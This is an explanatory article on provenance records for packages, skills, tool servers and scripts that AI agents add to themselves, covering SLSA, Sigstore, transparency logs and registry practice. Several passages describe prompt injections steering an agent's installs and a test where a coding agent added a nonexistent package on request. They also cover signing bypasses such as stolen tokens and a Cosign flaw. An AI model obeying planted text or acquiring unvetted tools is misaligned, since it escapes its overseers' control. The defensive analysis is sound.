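# Provenance requirements for capabilities an AI agent acquires on its own

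## How does an AI agent extend itself, and what does its overseer lose sight of?

Provenance requirements for AI agents are rules that call for a record of the code, instructions and tools an agent adds to itself while it works. The record covers where each one came from, who or what made it, and how. The idea comes from the software industry, which traces code to its source with digital signatures and specifications such as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how trustworthy the record of a build is. Those methods mostly assume that a person or a company's build system picks the code, but an AI agent can pick its own, even after the people responsible for the agent have finished checking it.

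An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and running code. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, loads tools, returns the results to the model and keeps the logs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface through which the model perceives and alters its surroundings, some management of the text the model sees, and controls such as limits and checks. An agent can gain new tools through the interface and new instructions as text, so it can change a great deal while its model stays the same.

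The overseer is the person or organisation answerable for what the agent does. In self-extension, an agent adds code, instructions or tools to itself after the overseer has approved the agent for use. Each addition is called an acquisition.

### The invoice agent

Suppose an accounts manager approves an agent and tells it to turn a folder of scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The agent's existing tools can read text files but not scans, so it installs a text-recognition package from a public registry. It then loads a skill (a folder of written instructions) for handling invoices. Some of the invoices are in foreign currencies, so it connects to a currency-conversion server run by another company. The layouts vary by supplier, so it writes its own script to parse them. An hour later the manager has the spreadsheet and no particular reason to check how the agent produced it.

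| | What the manager knew at approval | What is true an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A command shell and the standard Python tools | Also a text-recognition package, the further packages it requires, and a new script |
| Instructions | The manager's own | Also those of the skill's author |
| Outside companies that receive data | The model's provider | Also the operator of the currency server |
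| Abilities | Reading text files, writing spreadsheets | Also reading scans, converting sums, sorting suppliers' layouts |
| Access | One folder, the shell, the open internet | The same |

The last row is the awkward one. A review of the agent's access rights on Monday afternoon would find nothing to report.

### Four routes in

Agents often install a package, meaning code published for reuse, in response to an error message. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent acts, observes the result and adjusts, so a missing package leads to an install and another attempt. Installing one package tends to bring in others. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) give the example of pandas, a Python library for handling data, which causes the installer to fetch five more packages. In an earlier experiment, *AI-Generated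 Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 projects, with a prompt that asked for every dependency and its version. The projects typically declared 3 packages and needed 37 on average, although for JavaScript and Java the second figure comes from the installer's dependency tree and so counts the packages installed, which may be more than the code uses when it runs. The agents chose the declared packages, and the installer added the rest based on the packages' own requirements. The installer can later list names and versions, but the list doesn't show why each package was installed, and a package installed from the command line need not appear in the project's own list of requirements.

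A skill is a folder containing text that the model reads and follows, often with scripts. Anthropic, which devised the format, requires only a name and a description at the head of the main file, SKILL.md. The agent reads both at startup for every installed skill and uses them to judge when the skill applies. Neither field records the skill's origin, so what the overseer can learn about the publisher depends on the tool that fetched the folder. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a public registry called *ClawHub*, with one command to search for skills and another to install them. The agent loads the new skill in its next session. One skill is itself for getting other skills, and its description, which agent-skills.md's *ClawHub CLI* page reproduces, recommends it for when "you need to fetch new skills on the fly".

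This practice is now common. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), announced on 22 October, reports 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installs and more than 70 agent platforms that support the format. It does not separate installs by people from installs by agents. Security guidance for those who write and install skills is still on a proposed roadmap. Developers can already declare such add-ons in a manifest and fix their versions in a lockfile. However, *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (2026) examined 126 repositories that use one tool for this and found that the lockfiles often listed more agents than the manifests did.

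An agent can choose a remote tool server and use its tools without any of their code reaching the agent's machine. The agent connects, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections, and the server returns a list of functions with descriptions for the model to read. Each call then sends data to the server and returns an answer. Whoever runs the server controls the code behind each call and can replace it between calls. The overseer has only the server's address in a configuration file and whatever calls and replies the harness logged.

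Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools for changing things, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65%. The rest went to tools for reading or analysing. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures mainly reflect servers that people download and run themselves, since there is less public data on hosted servers.

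An agent can also write its own script, which has no publisher, version number or earlier users; the agent both made it and chose it. The script may be deleted with the session's workspace, leaving the harness's log as the only copy, or it may be kept permanently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that distil an agent's past runs into skills for later tasks. People already let agents write much of their code. In 41% of the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and users typically found errors only when they inspected the output. Code that one agent writes may also become another agent's remote tool. Stein detected AI help in 62% of the new MCP servers of February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

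### Capability, permission and artifact

A capability is something the agent can do. A permission is what its environment lets it access, such as files, networks or accounts. An artifact is a fixed set of bytes that someone can fetch and run or read, and it is one way an agent can gain a capability. The invoice agent gained the capability to read scans while its permissions did not change. It could have gained the same capability from a remote server or from code it wrote itself, so an overseer cannot rule out the capability by blocking one package. An artifact that is harmless in an agent confined to one folder may be dangerous in an agent with access to the payroll.

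Some papers, including *L3M* (2026) and *Agent libOS* (2026), use "capability" to mean permission. These two describe systems that hold permissions fixed while the agent extends itself. In *L3M*, a tool that the agent writes can reach only what the agent could already reach. In *Agent libOS*, loading a skill grants no access to files, the shell or the network.

Self-extension matters even when an agent stays within its permissions, as this one did when it used the shell and internet connection the manager had given it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) draws a distinction that helps show why. A system's contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the resources it has, while its reachable capabilities include whatever it could do with resources it can obtain from its current situation. The paper's example is GPT-4, which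 may fail to add two six-digit numbers but, with a web browser, could find a calculator.

On Monday morning the manager knew the contextual set but unintentionally approved the reachable one. For an agent with a shell and a public registry, the reachable set includes much of what anyone has ever published, and nobody can test that in advance. Tight permissions shrink the set and are probably the better first defence, but the manager still can't see from them which part of it the agent has actually acquired. Unwelcome surprises can also happen within the permitted limits. For example, the currency server's operator now receives amounts from the company's invoices over a connection the manager allowed.

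### What the safety test covered

Someone may well have tested the agent before it acquired new tools. But a safety evaluation measures how a system behaves, or what it can do, under particular conditions, including the tools it has at the time. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores from direct use of a model do not carry over to deployments in which other software wraps the model, and it advises evaluators to treat the model, prompt and wrapping software as a single system. Tools can also change what an agent is able to do. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave MCP tools to models that operate a computer, and most of the models became more accurate and needed fewer steps.

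Text alone can give an agent a new capability. Sharkey and colleagues consider a model that cannot attack computer systems on its own but has documentation for attack software in its system prompt. The model can learn from the documentation as it reads, so the system as a whole may be dangerous. A skill is the same kind of documentation, but the agent can load it partway through a job. They also recommend auditing any decision that expands the resources available to an AI system. This works when a developer proposes the change and waits for the audit, but an agent that extends itself makes the change without submitting a proposal that anyone could audit.

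Most acquisitions, such as a text-recognition package, surely change nothing that a safety evaluator cares about. But the overseer cannot tell the trivial additions from the serious ones without knowing what they are. A trial run is a poor guide to what an agent will add, since Vangala and Malik found that a single agent rarely chooses the same dependencies when it repeats a task.

### How an agent differs from a developer who installs software

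Human developers don't set a very high standard for provenance. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* cites a study in which more than 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (files that combine code and text) did not document the outside packages they rely on. People also install code they have not read. But an agent that acquires capabilities on its own differs from human developers in ways that matter for an audit.

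An agent extends itself quickly and makes many choices along the way. It can go from an error message to a new package to another attempt without pausing long enough for a colleague to object. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests that agents had written. A pull request is a proposal to change a shared body of code, so a person at least had a chance to review each of those changes. The invoice agent's installs went straight onto the machine, with no such chance for review.

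A developer who looks up a package will usually see who publishes it and when it last changed, and may notice that something is off. An agent can install a package from its name alone, often without anyone reading the package's page first. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that checks dependencies as an agent writes them down. In one test, the coding agent Claude Code was asked to add a package without looking for it in the registry. The package did not exist, but Claude Code complied, and only the tool's separate check stopped its edit to the project's manifest.

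That request stood in for a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. Because the researchers gave it openly, the test shows readiness to comply more than weakness against hidden text. That weakness still matters a good deal for self-extension, because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of input, so a line on a scanned invoice might steer what the agent installs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, regard this as especially dangerous, since an injection that leads to a new tool widens what the agent can do for the rest of the session, while an ordinary one causes a single bad action. Acquisitions can also steer later acquisitions. For example, the agent may have found the currency server through a recommendation in the invoice skill. *Defensible Design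 for OpenClaw* (2026) points out that every extension brings new prompts and assumptions, which the agent acts on inside a loop that can already browse, read and write.

An agent's actions are easier to audit than a person's because its commands pass through a harness that can record them, and few companies have anything like that for their staff. But a manager can later ask a developer why they picked a package, while the agent's reasons are lost unless something recorded them.

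### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who arrives on Tuesday would want the same four answers about each of the invoice agent's acquisitions.

1. What was added? A name is rarely enough, because the thing behind the name can change. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the point about logs: once people can redefine an action, an entry that names it no longer shows what the action meant at the time. For a package, a skill or a script, the auditor wants the exact bytes, or a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does. The currency server offers no bytes to fingerprint.

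2. Where did it come from? This is the home ground of signatures and build records. For the agent's own script the honest answer is "from the agent", which raises the further matter of what the agent had been reading when it wrote it.

3. Who decided? The manager asked for a spreadsheet, the IT department supplied the shell, the agent picked the package, and perhaps a skill by a stranger suggested it. Surapani and colleagues keep the human user, the operator who configures the agent and the agent itself apart for this reason, and hold that a model's choice should count as an input to an authorisation decision and never as the decision. In the invoice agent's hour nobody else made one.

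4. What can the agent do now? The answer depends on everything the agent has acquired, taken together with its permissions. The text-recognition package reads bank details off an invoice and the currency server accepts data from outside, and neither fact is alarming until both are true of one agent.

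## What can a signed provenance record prove?

Of the invoice agent's four acquisitions, the text-recognition package is the one the software industry is best prepared for. Call it scantext, an invented name, and suppose that its maintainers do everything right: they build each release on a hosted service and publish a signed provenance record beside it. The auditor who arrives on Tuesday then has a file and a record about the file. With the right checks, the record can support four claims:

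- These are the same bytes.
- This identity signed them.
- This process made them.
- This source went into them.

People tend to run these together as "the package is signed", which hides how much can go wrong while some of them are true.

### The same bytes

An auditor needs only a file's digest to check whether another file is identical to it. A cryptographic hash function H turns a message M of any length into a short digest H(M) of fixed length. The same message always gives the same digest, and nobody can in practice find two different messages that share one. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives a 256-bit digest. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) gives the example of handing someone the digest of a large file on a piece of paper. That person can then download the file over any connection, even an unreliable one, and check it by recomputing the digest. This works only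 while the hash function remains secure. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers showed a practical way to produce two messages with the same SHA-1 digest.

Package installers can already use a lockfile, which holds the digest of every package in a project, to reject any file that doesn't match. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a matching digest shows that the bytes have not changed since someone locked them, but not that they were ever the right bytes. If the harness recorded scantext's digest on Monday, the auditor can confirm that Tuesday's copy is the one the agent installed, but the digests will still match if an attacker replaced the file in the registry on Sunday.

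### Who signed them

A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the digest, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. According to SLSA's specification, a signature on its own carries only a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and verifier must agree on beforehand. It might mean "we made this" or "we tested this".

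A signature also no longer proves who signed a record once the private key leaks. If a project keeps its only key on an online machine to sign releases automatically, whoever breaks into that machine can sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF), which Nesbitt describes, limits the damage by splitting the work among several keys. The root keys stay offline and determine which other keys clients trust. The targets key signs the list of files and their digests. The snapshot key signs the current version number of that list, and the timestamp key, the only one that has to be online, signs a short-lived confirmation that the snapshot is fresh. An attacker who takes over the registry's online server gets the timestamp key and can keep clients on the current release for a while. But adding a package or changing a digest requires the targets key, and clients reject an older list because snapshot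 numbers only go up.

TUF protects the trip from the registry to the machine that installs the package. It is no help if the registry accepted a bad file in the first place. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, deals with the developer's end, and does so by nearly doing away with keys. Sigstore calls this keyless signing, although a key does exist briefly. Suppose that scantext's release workflow, the script that the build service runs for each release, is about to sign. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* covers most of what happens next:

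1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. The build service, say GitHub Actions, gives the workflow an identity token, which is a signed note of which workflow is running and in which repository.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs part of the token, to prove that it holds the private key.
4. Fulcio checks the token against the issuer's published keys. It then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity, valid for 10 minutes according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page.
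5. The program signs, uploads the signature and the certificate to a public log called Rekor, and destroys the private key.

A deleted key can't be stolen, but anyone who gets hold of the workflow's token can sign as the workflow. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts any valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. The signature therefore shows who controlled an account or a running build during a few particular minutes. For scantext, the identity is a file called release.yml in a certain repository, not a person.

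The signature algorithm may need replacing before long, because a large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA with the P-256 curve, which Sigstore uses almost everywhere. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how the security firm made the algorithm configurable and implemented two post-quantum alternatives. The Sigstore project expects the change to break existing clients. An overseer who wants to keep records for years should probably plan for this.

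### How they were made

An attestation is a signed, written claim about an artifact, so it can record how someone built a package, which a bare signature can't. The common format is the in-toto statement. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement's subject identifies one or more artifacts by digest, its predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and its predicate contains the claim. The same format can carry a build record, a vulnerability scan or a code review. An outer envelope holds the signature.

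For builds, SLSA defines the predicate. Here is a shortened record for scantext, with plain names where a real one has full web addresses:

```
subject
  name:                 scantext-2.4.1.whl
  digest (sha256):      9f2c...e1

predicateType:          SLSA build provenance, version 1

predicate
  buildDefinition
    buildType:          GitHub Actions workflow
    externalParameters
      repository:       scantext/scantext
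      ref:              refs/tags/v2.4.1
      workflow:         release.yml
    resolvedDependencies
      scantext/scantext at commit 7be0...41
  runDetails
    builder id:         GitHub-hosted runner
    finishedOn:         2026-11-03T09:14:22Z
```

The external parameters are inputs that someone outside the build service can choose. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a verifier has to check each one. The builder id represents everything the verifier must trust to run the build faithfully and record it correctly, including the hardware and the staff. The resolved dependencies are what the build fetched, including the exact commit (saved version) of the source code. The build service only has to make its best effort to list them all.

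### The public log

By the time the agent installs scantext, the signing certificate has been expired for weeks. The verifier needs evidence that the signature was made during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid, which a time-stamped log entry can provide. The log is useful only if its operator can't rewrite it without being detected. A tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree, ensures this.

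The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains at the top. If h(L, K) is hash number K at level L, counting from zero, then:

h(0, K) = H(record K)

h(L+1, K) = H(h(L, 2K), h(L, 2K+1))

Cox gives the example of a log of 16 records, whose top hash is h(4, 0). To show that record 9 is in it, the log supplies four hashes: h(0, 8), h(1, 5), h(2, 3) and h(3, 0). The client hashes record 9 itself and combines the result with h(0, 8) to get h(1, 4). It combines that with h(1, 5) to get h(2, 2), then with h(2, 3) to get h(3, 1), and finally with h(3, 0) to get the top hash. If this matches the top hash the log has signed, record 9 is in the log. Changing one bit of the record would change every hash computed from it.

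An inclusion proof for a log of N records needs about log₂ N hashes. Since 2³⁰ is just over a billion, the proof for a log of a billion records needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, those hashes total less than a kilobyte.

A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new records only at the end. A client that remembers the last top hash it saw can demand this proof before accepting a new top hash, so the operator can't delete an entry that the client has relied on. A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else. Cox notes that the operator would then have to maintain the false version for that victim indefinitely, and that the victim would expose the discrepancy by comparing top hashes with anyone else. Independent parties called witnesses routinely make such comparisons. NVIDIA's documentation lists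 built-in witnessing among the features of Rekor v2, the redesigned log. Version 2 is running, but Sigstore still uses version 1 by default.

### Checking the record

A signed record has no effect until someone checks it. The verifier first needs a list of the builders it trusts and how far it trusts each one, and a policy that lists what scantext's record should contain. It can then check the record as follows.

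1. Recompute the digest. The verifier hashes the file it actually has and compares the result with the subject of the record. The file's name doesn't count, since in-toto matches subjects purely by digest.

2. Check the signature and the identity. The signature must fit the public key in the certificate, and the certificate must lead back to Fulcio's root certificate, which the verifier obtained through TUF. The identity must also be the expected one, namely release.yml in scantext's repository, as vouched for by GitHub. Fulcio issues certificates to anyone, so an attacker can easily get a valid one for a workflow of their own.

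3. Check the log. The inclusion proof must lead to a top hash that the log signed, and the time must fall within the certificate's 10 minutes. The entry must also be about this package. That may sound too obvious to need a check, but Cosign, Sigstore's own tool for signing and verifying, got it wrong. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes how someone could make an artifact pass by attaching an unrelated entry, until versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

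4. Look up the builder. The verifier confirms that this signer may speak for this builder and reads off the level of trust from its own list. A builder may claim a high level, and a sceptical verifier may still grant it a lower one.

5. Compare the source and the other parameters with the policy. SLSA gives several examples of records that are genuine and should fail here: a build from someone's fork (copy) of the repository, a build from an experimental branch, and a build that used debug.yml where the policy expects release.yml. If the record contains a parameter that the policy doesn't mention, the verifier should reject it.

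Checking the identity and comparing the source with the policy both require prior knowledge of the package. Someone must already have decided that scantext comes from scantext/scantext. SLSA suggests three ways to form such expectations. The producer can publish them, the package's name can itself be the address of its source repository (as in the Go language), or the verifier can accept whatever the first version's record contains and raise an alarm when a later version's record differs. The last option, called trust on first use, offers no protection when an agent first installs a package.

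### Who could have tampered with the record

The same record may be strong or weak evidence, depending on who could have interfered with the build that produced it. SLSA's Build Track grades this on three levels in the current specification, version 1.2, plus a level 0 for packages that meet none of the requirements.

| Level | What the build service must do | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
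| Build L1 | Produce a record of how it built the package. The record may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | Run the build on hosted infrastructure, and generate and sign the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | Also keep the signing key out of the build's reach and keep builds from affecting one another | Tampering during the build |

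L2 and L3 differ in how much they restrict the tenant, which is SLSA's term for the party whose build it is. For scantext the tenant is the maintainers, but an attacker who gets code into their build has the same powers. At L2 the service must have some protection against a tenant tampering with the record, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it, and the build steps are allowed to run where they can reach the signing key. At L3 the build steps must not be able to reach the key. One build must also be unable to influence another, whether by altering the memory of a concurrent build, leaving something behind for the next one, or planting false entries in a shared cache.

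In May 2026, attackers published malicious TanStack packages that carried valid attestations. According to SLSA's discussion of the attack, a verifier at L2 trusts each developer who can influence the build, while a verifier at L3 trusts the build service. Packages published with the built-in provenance of npm, the main JavaScript registry, reach L2. On GitHub, developers who want L3 have to call a shared workflow rather than write their own, so verifiers have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

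L3 still guarantees fairly little. A build may download anything while it runs, and the list of dependencies is only a best effort. L3 does not cover a malicious employee of the build service. The build steps may even report the digest of their own output. The specification argues that this does no harm, because any build could have copied a file from elsewhere and output it unchanged, and a false report from the wrong repository would fail the source check anyway. But "this process made them" may then mean only that the process copied the files or reported their digests.

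### What happened to the source

The build record shows which commit was built, but not how that commit came about. SLSA 1.2 added a Source Track with four levels to cover this. At Source L1, the project keeps its code in a version control system, which gives every revision its own identifier. At L2, the system preserves the history and issues an attestation for each new revision, with evidence of who made the change and when. At L3, it also enforces the project's own rules on chosen branches, such as a rule that every change must pass the tests. If the project suspends a rule, it can claim to have followed that rule continuously only from the first revision made after the rule is restored. L4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, although a project may grant a trusted robot a permanent exemption.

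A verifier can link the two tracks by taking the commit's digest from scantext's build record and looking for a source attestation with that digest as its subject. An attacker who has taken over one maintainer's account then needs a second person to approve a change before the verifier will accept a package built from it.

SLSA lists well-known weaknesses of review that it doesn't address: two reviewers who collude, a harmful change that looks harmless, and a reviewer who approves without reading. The specification also defines source as something that persons wrote or reviewed, and it does not trace provenance back any further.

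### The other packages

The scantext package depends on other packages, and an artifact's SLSA level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. SLSA was deliberately designed this way because if every dependency had to reach a level first, nobody could make progress until the oldest parts of the chain had done so. A conscientious overseer would therefore have to check a separate record for each package, and Vangala and colleagues found an average of 37 packages in agent-written projects.

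A verification summary lets one verifier check artifacts for many users. The verifier checks an artifact and its attestations against a policy and signs a short statement of the result. The statement identifies the artifact by digest and includes the policy, whether the artifact passed and the level it reached. It can also include the number of dependencies at each level. The sample in SLSA's specification lists five dependencies at Build L3, seven at L2 and one at L1. A company could have its security team issue summaries and set the harness to accept only packages that come with one.

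The harness must check the summary's signature, digest and result, and also the address for which the verifier issued it. If it doesn't check the address, an attacker can submit a malicious package under its own name, obtain a valid summary for it, and put both in scantext's place. The package and summary would match, so only the address would reveal the swap. A summary also doesn't protect against a careless or compromised verifier.

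A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, mainly useful for finding known vulnerabilities and checking licences. If researchers discover a flaw in a library for decoding images, the overseer can use a bill of materials to find out in minutes whether scantext includes that library. Scantext's build record is a poor substitute, since its list of dependencies may be incomplete and need not give version numbers. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own framework to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible. A project can also put its bill of materials in an in-toto statement and sign it. The signature shows who vouches for the list, but the list may still have gaps.

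### What the claims leave out

Each claim can be true of a package that nobody should install.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be true of a bad package |
|---|---|---|
| These are the same bytes | The digests match | The bytes were bad when someone first recorded them |
| This identity signed them | Signature, certificate and log entry | An attacker had taken over the account or stolen the token |
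| This process made them | A record from a builder that the verifier trusts | The attacker's code ran inside the build |
| This source went into them | The repository and commit in the record, and any source attestations | A maintainer wrote the malicious code |

Checking all four still catches a good deal. In the xz attack of 2024, a trusted maintainer of a widely used compression tool added malicious code to a release archive while preparing it by hand. Nesbitt explains how in-toto, which is more than the statement format, could have caught this. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps of the release process, the keys authorised for each step and the rules for which files may pass between steps. Each step then produces a signed record of the digests of its inputs and outputs. A layout for xz could have required the packaging step to use exactly the files in the tagged source.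 Verification would then have failed, because the archive contained files that the tagged source lacked.

But the attacker was a maintainer, who could have committed those files to the repository first. The chain would then have been unbroken from source to package. At Source L4, a second person would have had to approve the change, but might not have noticed anything wrong. Some producers are themselves malicious. SLSA's example is SpySheriff, malware that its makers offered as protection against spyware. They could have signed it, built it at L3 and reviewed every line, and all four claims would have been true.

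The record also doesn't describe what the package does. No field in scantext's record shows whether the code only reads images or also sends them somewhere, so the record doesn't answer the auditor's fourth question, what the agent can do now. An overseer who wants evidence on that has to get it elsewhere, for example by reading the code, scanning it or running it in isolation. Someone can record the results as further attestations about the same digest, but confidence in what the code does comes from the scan or the review.

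This is why SLSA separates evidence from policy. Provenance is evidence of what happened during a build, and the overseer sets the policy for what is good enough. A reasonable policy for the invoice agent might require packages to come from the expected repository, at Build L2 or above, with a recent vulnerability scan. The accounts manager had no policy, so even a perfect record for scantext would have changed nothing on Monday.

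### Someone has to watch the log

Suppose an attacker takes over scantext's release workflow and publishes a poisoned version. The signature is valid, the log includes it, and the builder, repository and workflow all match the policy. The log entry may be the clearest trace of the attack, but it looks like every other entry. To recognise it, someone has to know that scantext had no release planned for that day.

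Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a log stops anyone from hiding or removing an entry, so people who look will find bad entries, but it does not keep them out. The firm has been preparing a tool, rekor-monitor, that alerts maintainers whenever a new entry uses their repository's identity. Go developers can subscribe to a hosted service, GopherWatch, that alerts them to new versions of their packages. In December 2025 Trail of Bits described a similar hosted service for Sigstore as a possible next step, so until someone offers one, maintainers have to set up a monitor themselves. Sigstore leaves it to users, not Fulcio, to look for unauthorised certificates, and warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go unnoticed if no outside party monitors the logs.

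The package's maintainers, who are often volunteers, are therefore the people who can spot a false release. The accounts manager could subscribe to every scantext alert and still not know which ones were suspicious. The alert also comes after the release. A developer who updates packages monthly will usually hear of a compromise before installing the affected version, but the invoice agent may install it before any maintainer has read the alert.

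The log is more useful to the auditor on Tuesday. Once the maintainers discover the break-in, they can use the log to find the digests of the files the attacker signed, and the auditor can compare these with the digest from the agent's machine. This works only if the harness kept that digest. The harness should also keep the provenance record, because Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announcement says that the new log does not store attestations and that users should save them alongside the artifacts.

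## Does provenance work when an agent installs published packages?

The invoice agent uses pip, Python's standard installer, to install scantext from PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Scantext's maintainers have published a signed record beside the file, but pip doesn't check it, so the install would go the same way if the record were forged or missing.

Package registries already provide provenance records, and free tools can check them, so any problems with provenance for packages are likely to be worse on the other three routes.

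### Which registries carry records

Much of the recent growth comes from trusted publishing, in which a project's release workflow identifies itself to the registry with a short-lived token, so the project no longer has to store a long-lived one that someone could steal. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and RubyGems, crates.io, npm and NuGet had followed by September 2025. A signed record is easy to add once the registry has identified the workflow, and since July 2025 npm has added one by default to releases published this way.

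Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that npm's provenance describes the build, including the repository, commit and workflow, while PyPI's usual attestation describes only the upload, showing which workflow published the file. PyPI also accepts build provenance, but even a recent release of pip carries only the upload record. A full build record like scantext's would be unusual on PyPI.

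The shares in the table below come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. The last column comes from *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026), which tested 25 package managers with their default settings.

| Registry | Record a release can carry | Share of the sample | Does the installer check signatures by default? |
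|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Build provenance and an upload record | 43% of packages | No. npm can if configured; pnpm, Yarn and Bun have missing or incomplete checks |
| PyPI (Python) | Usually an upload record | 40% of packages | No. pip, uv and Poetry have missing or incomplete checks |
| crates.io (Rust) | The registry's own note of the workflow, with no attestation | 13% of packages | There are no signatures to check |
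| RubyGems (Ruby) | Sigstore attestation | 5.9% of releases | No, but possible if configured |
| Maven Central (Java) | Compulsory signature with the developer's own key; optional Sigstore signature | 99% of packages; 0.1% of releases | No, but possible if configured |

An agent will find records less often than these shares suggest, because the sample excludes packages that rarely publish releases. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of each package in npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% had a record. Even among the 50 most-downloaded npm packages, *I audited the top 50 npm packages* found build provenance for just 6 in April 2026. Santos-Grueiro found it for 51.4% of popular npm packages that release regularly. The top 50 consists largely of small utilities that other packages depend on, and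 some of these may go years without a new release.

This matters because an agent rarely installs one package at a time. The average agent-written project has 37 packages. If nine out of ten packages carried a valid record, far more than do today, and each package's chance was independent, the probability that all 37 had one would be 0.9³⁷, or about 2%. The true figure would be higher because related packages often share a publisher, but a harness that required a record for every package would still block most installs.

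### What the installer checks

Ryan tested what happens if an attacker takes over a registry's servers. He ran each package manager in a container, while another program intercepted packages from the registry and added malicious code to them. The attack succeeded if that code ran. Only Go's tools and vcpkg, a package manager for C and C++, verified every package they downloaded. Another nine did so if the project already had a lockfile, and pip needed a lockfile and extra steps.

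A lockfile is little help when an agent installs a new package, because nobody has yet recorded the right digest. The agent could check a signature instead, but only Go's tools checked signatures by default.

The registries have put more effort into showing the records to people. In November 2026 PyPI redesigned its project pages and added a security tab, following research that OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes. The researchers found that less experienced users lacked the context to interpret the technical details, and most users cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. The new tab may help a developer comparing text-recognition packages, but not an agent that installs one by name.

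The harness could fetch the same information from PyPI's API and check it before the install. PyPI lets projects add attestations after they upload a file, so unless the harness keeps a copy of what it fetched, an auditor might later see an attestation that did not exist when the agent installed the package.

### How agents choose packages

Provenance can show that scantext comes from its maintainers, but not that the agent was right to pick it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* compared 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and by people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. Overall, agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed (924 against 826), while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced (1,975 against 659).

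The researchers don't know whether the agents and the people were doing similar work, and someone who sets out to fix vulnerabilities will fix more of them. Of the vulnerabilities people introduced, 23.3% were critical, compared with 12.0% of those the agents introduced. But in 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a patched version already existed. Moving to it required a new major version, which often breaks existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the people's. Perhaps the agents were recalling old version numbers from their training data.

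*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tests ten models on PinTrace, a set of Python tasks from Stack Overflow. It assesses whether a library version is safe separately from whether it is compatible, since code can run without errors on a version with a known flaw. The tasks skew towards earlier years, with 313 from 2020 and only 40 from 2025, so the results may not apply to newer libraries.

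A provenance check would catch none of these choices. An outdated version of scantext can have a provenance record as genuine as the latest version's, so the harness needs a separate check against a vulnerability database.

Agents may not add packages very often, at least in work they submit for review. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests. The agents gave a version for 75% of the new dependencies, but this included ranges such as "below 2.0", which don't fix the exact version installed. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) points out that a project controls the versions of only its direct dependencies. Even if an agent pins those to exact versions, the packages they depend on can still change unless a lockfile fixes them too.

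The 1.3% figure deserves some caution. Both studies of pull requests draw on the same collection, but *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* attributes about 24,000 additions to agents, while Twist and Zhang count 2,128 new dependencies. Twist and Zhang cover fewer programming languages, though that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. How each study detects a new dependency probably matters a good deal.

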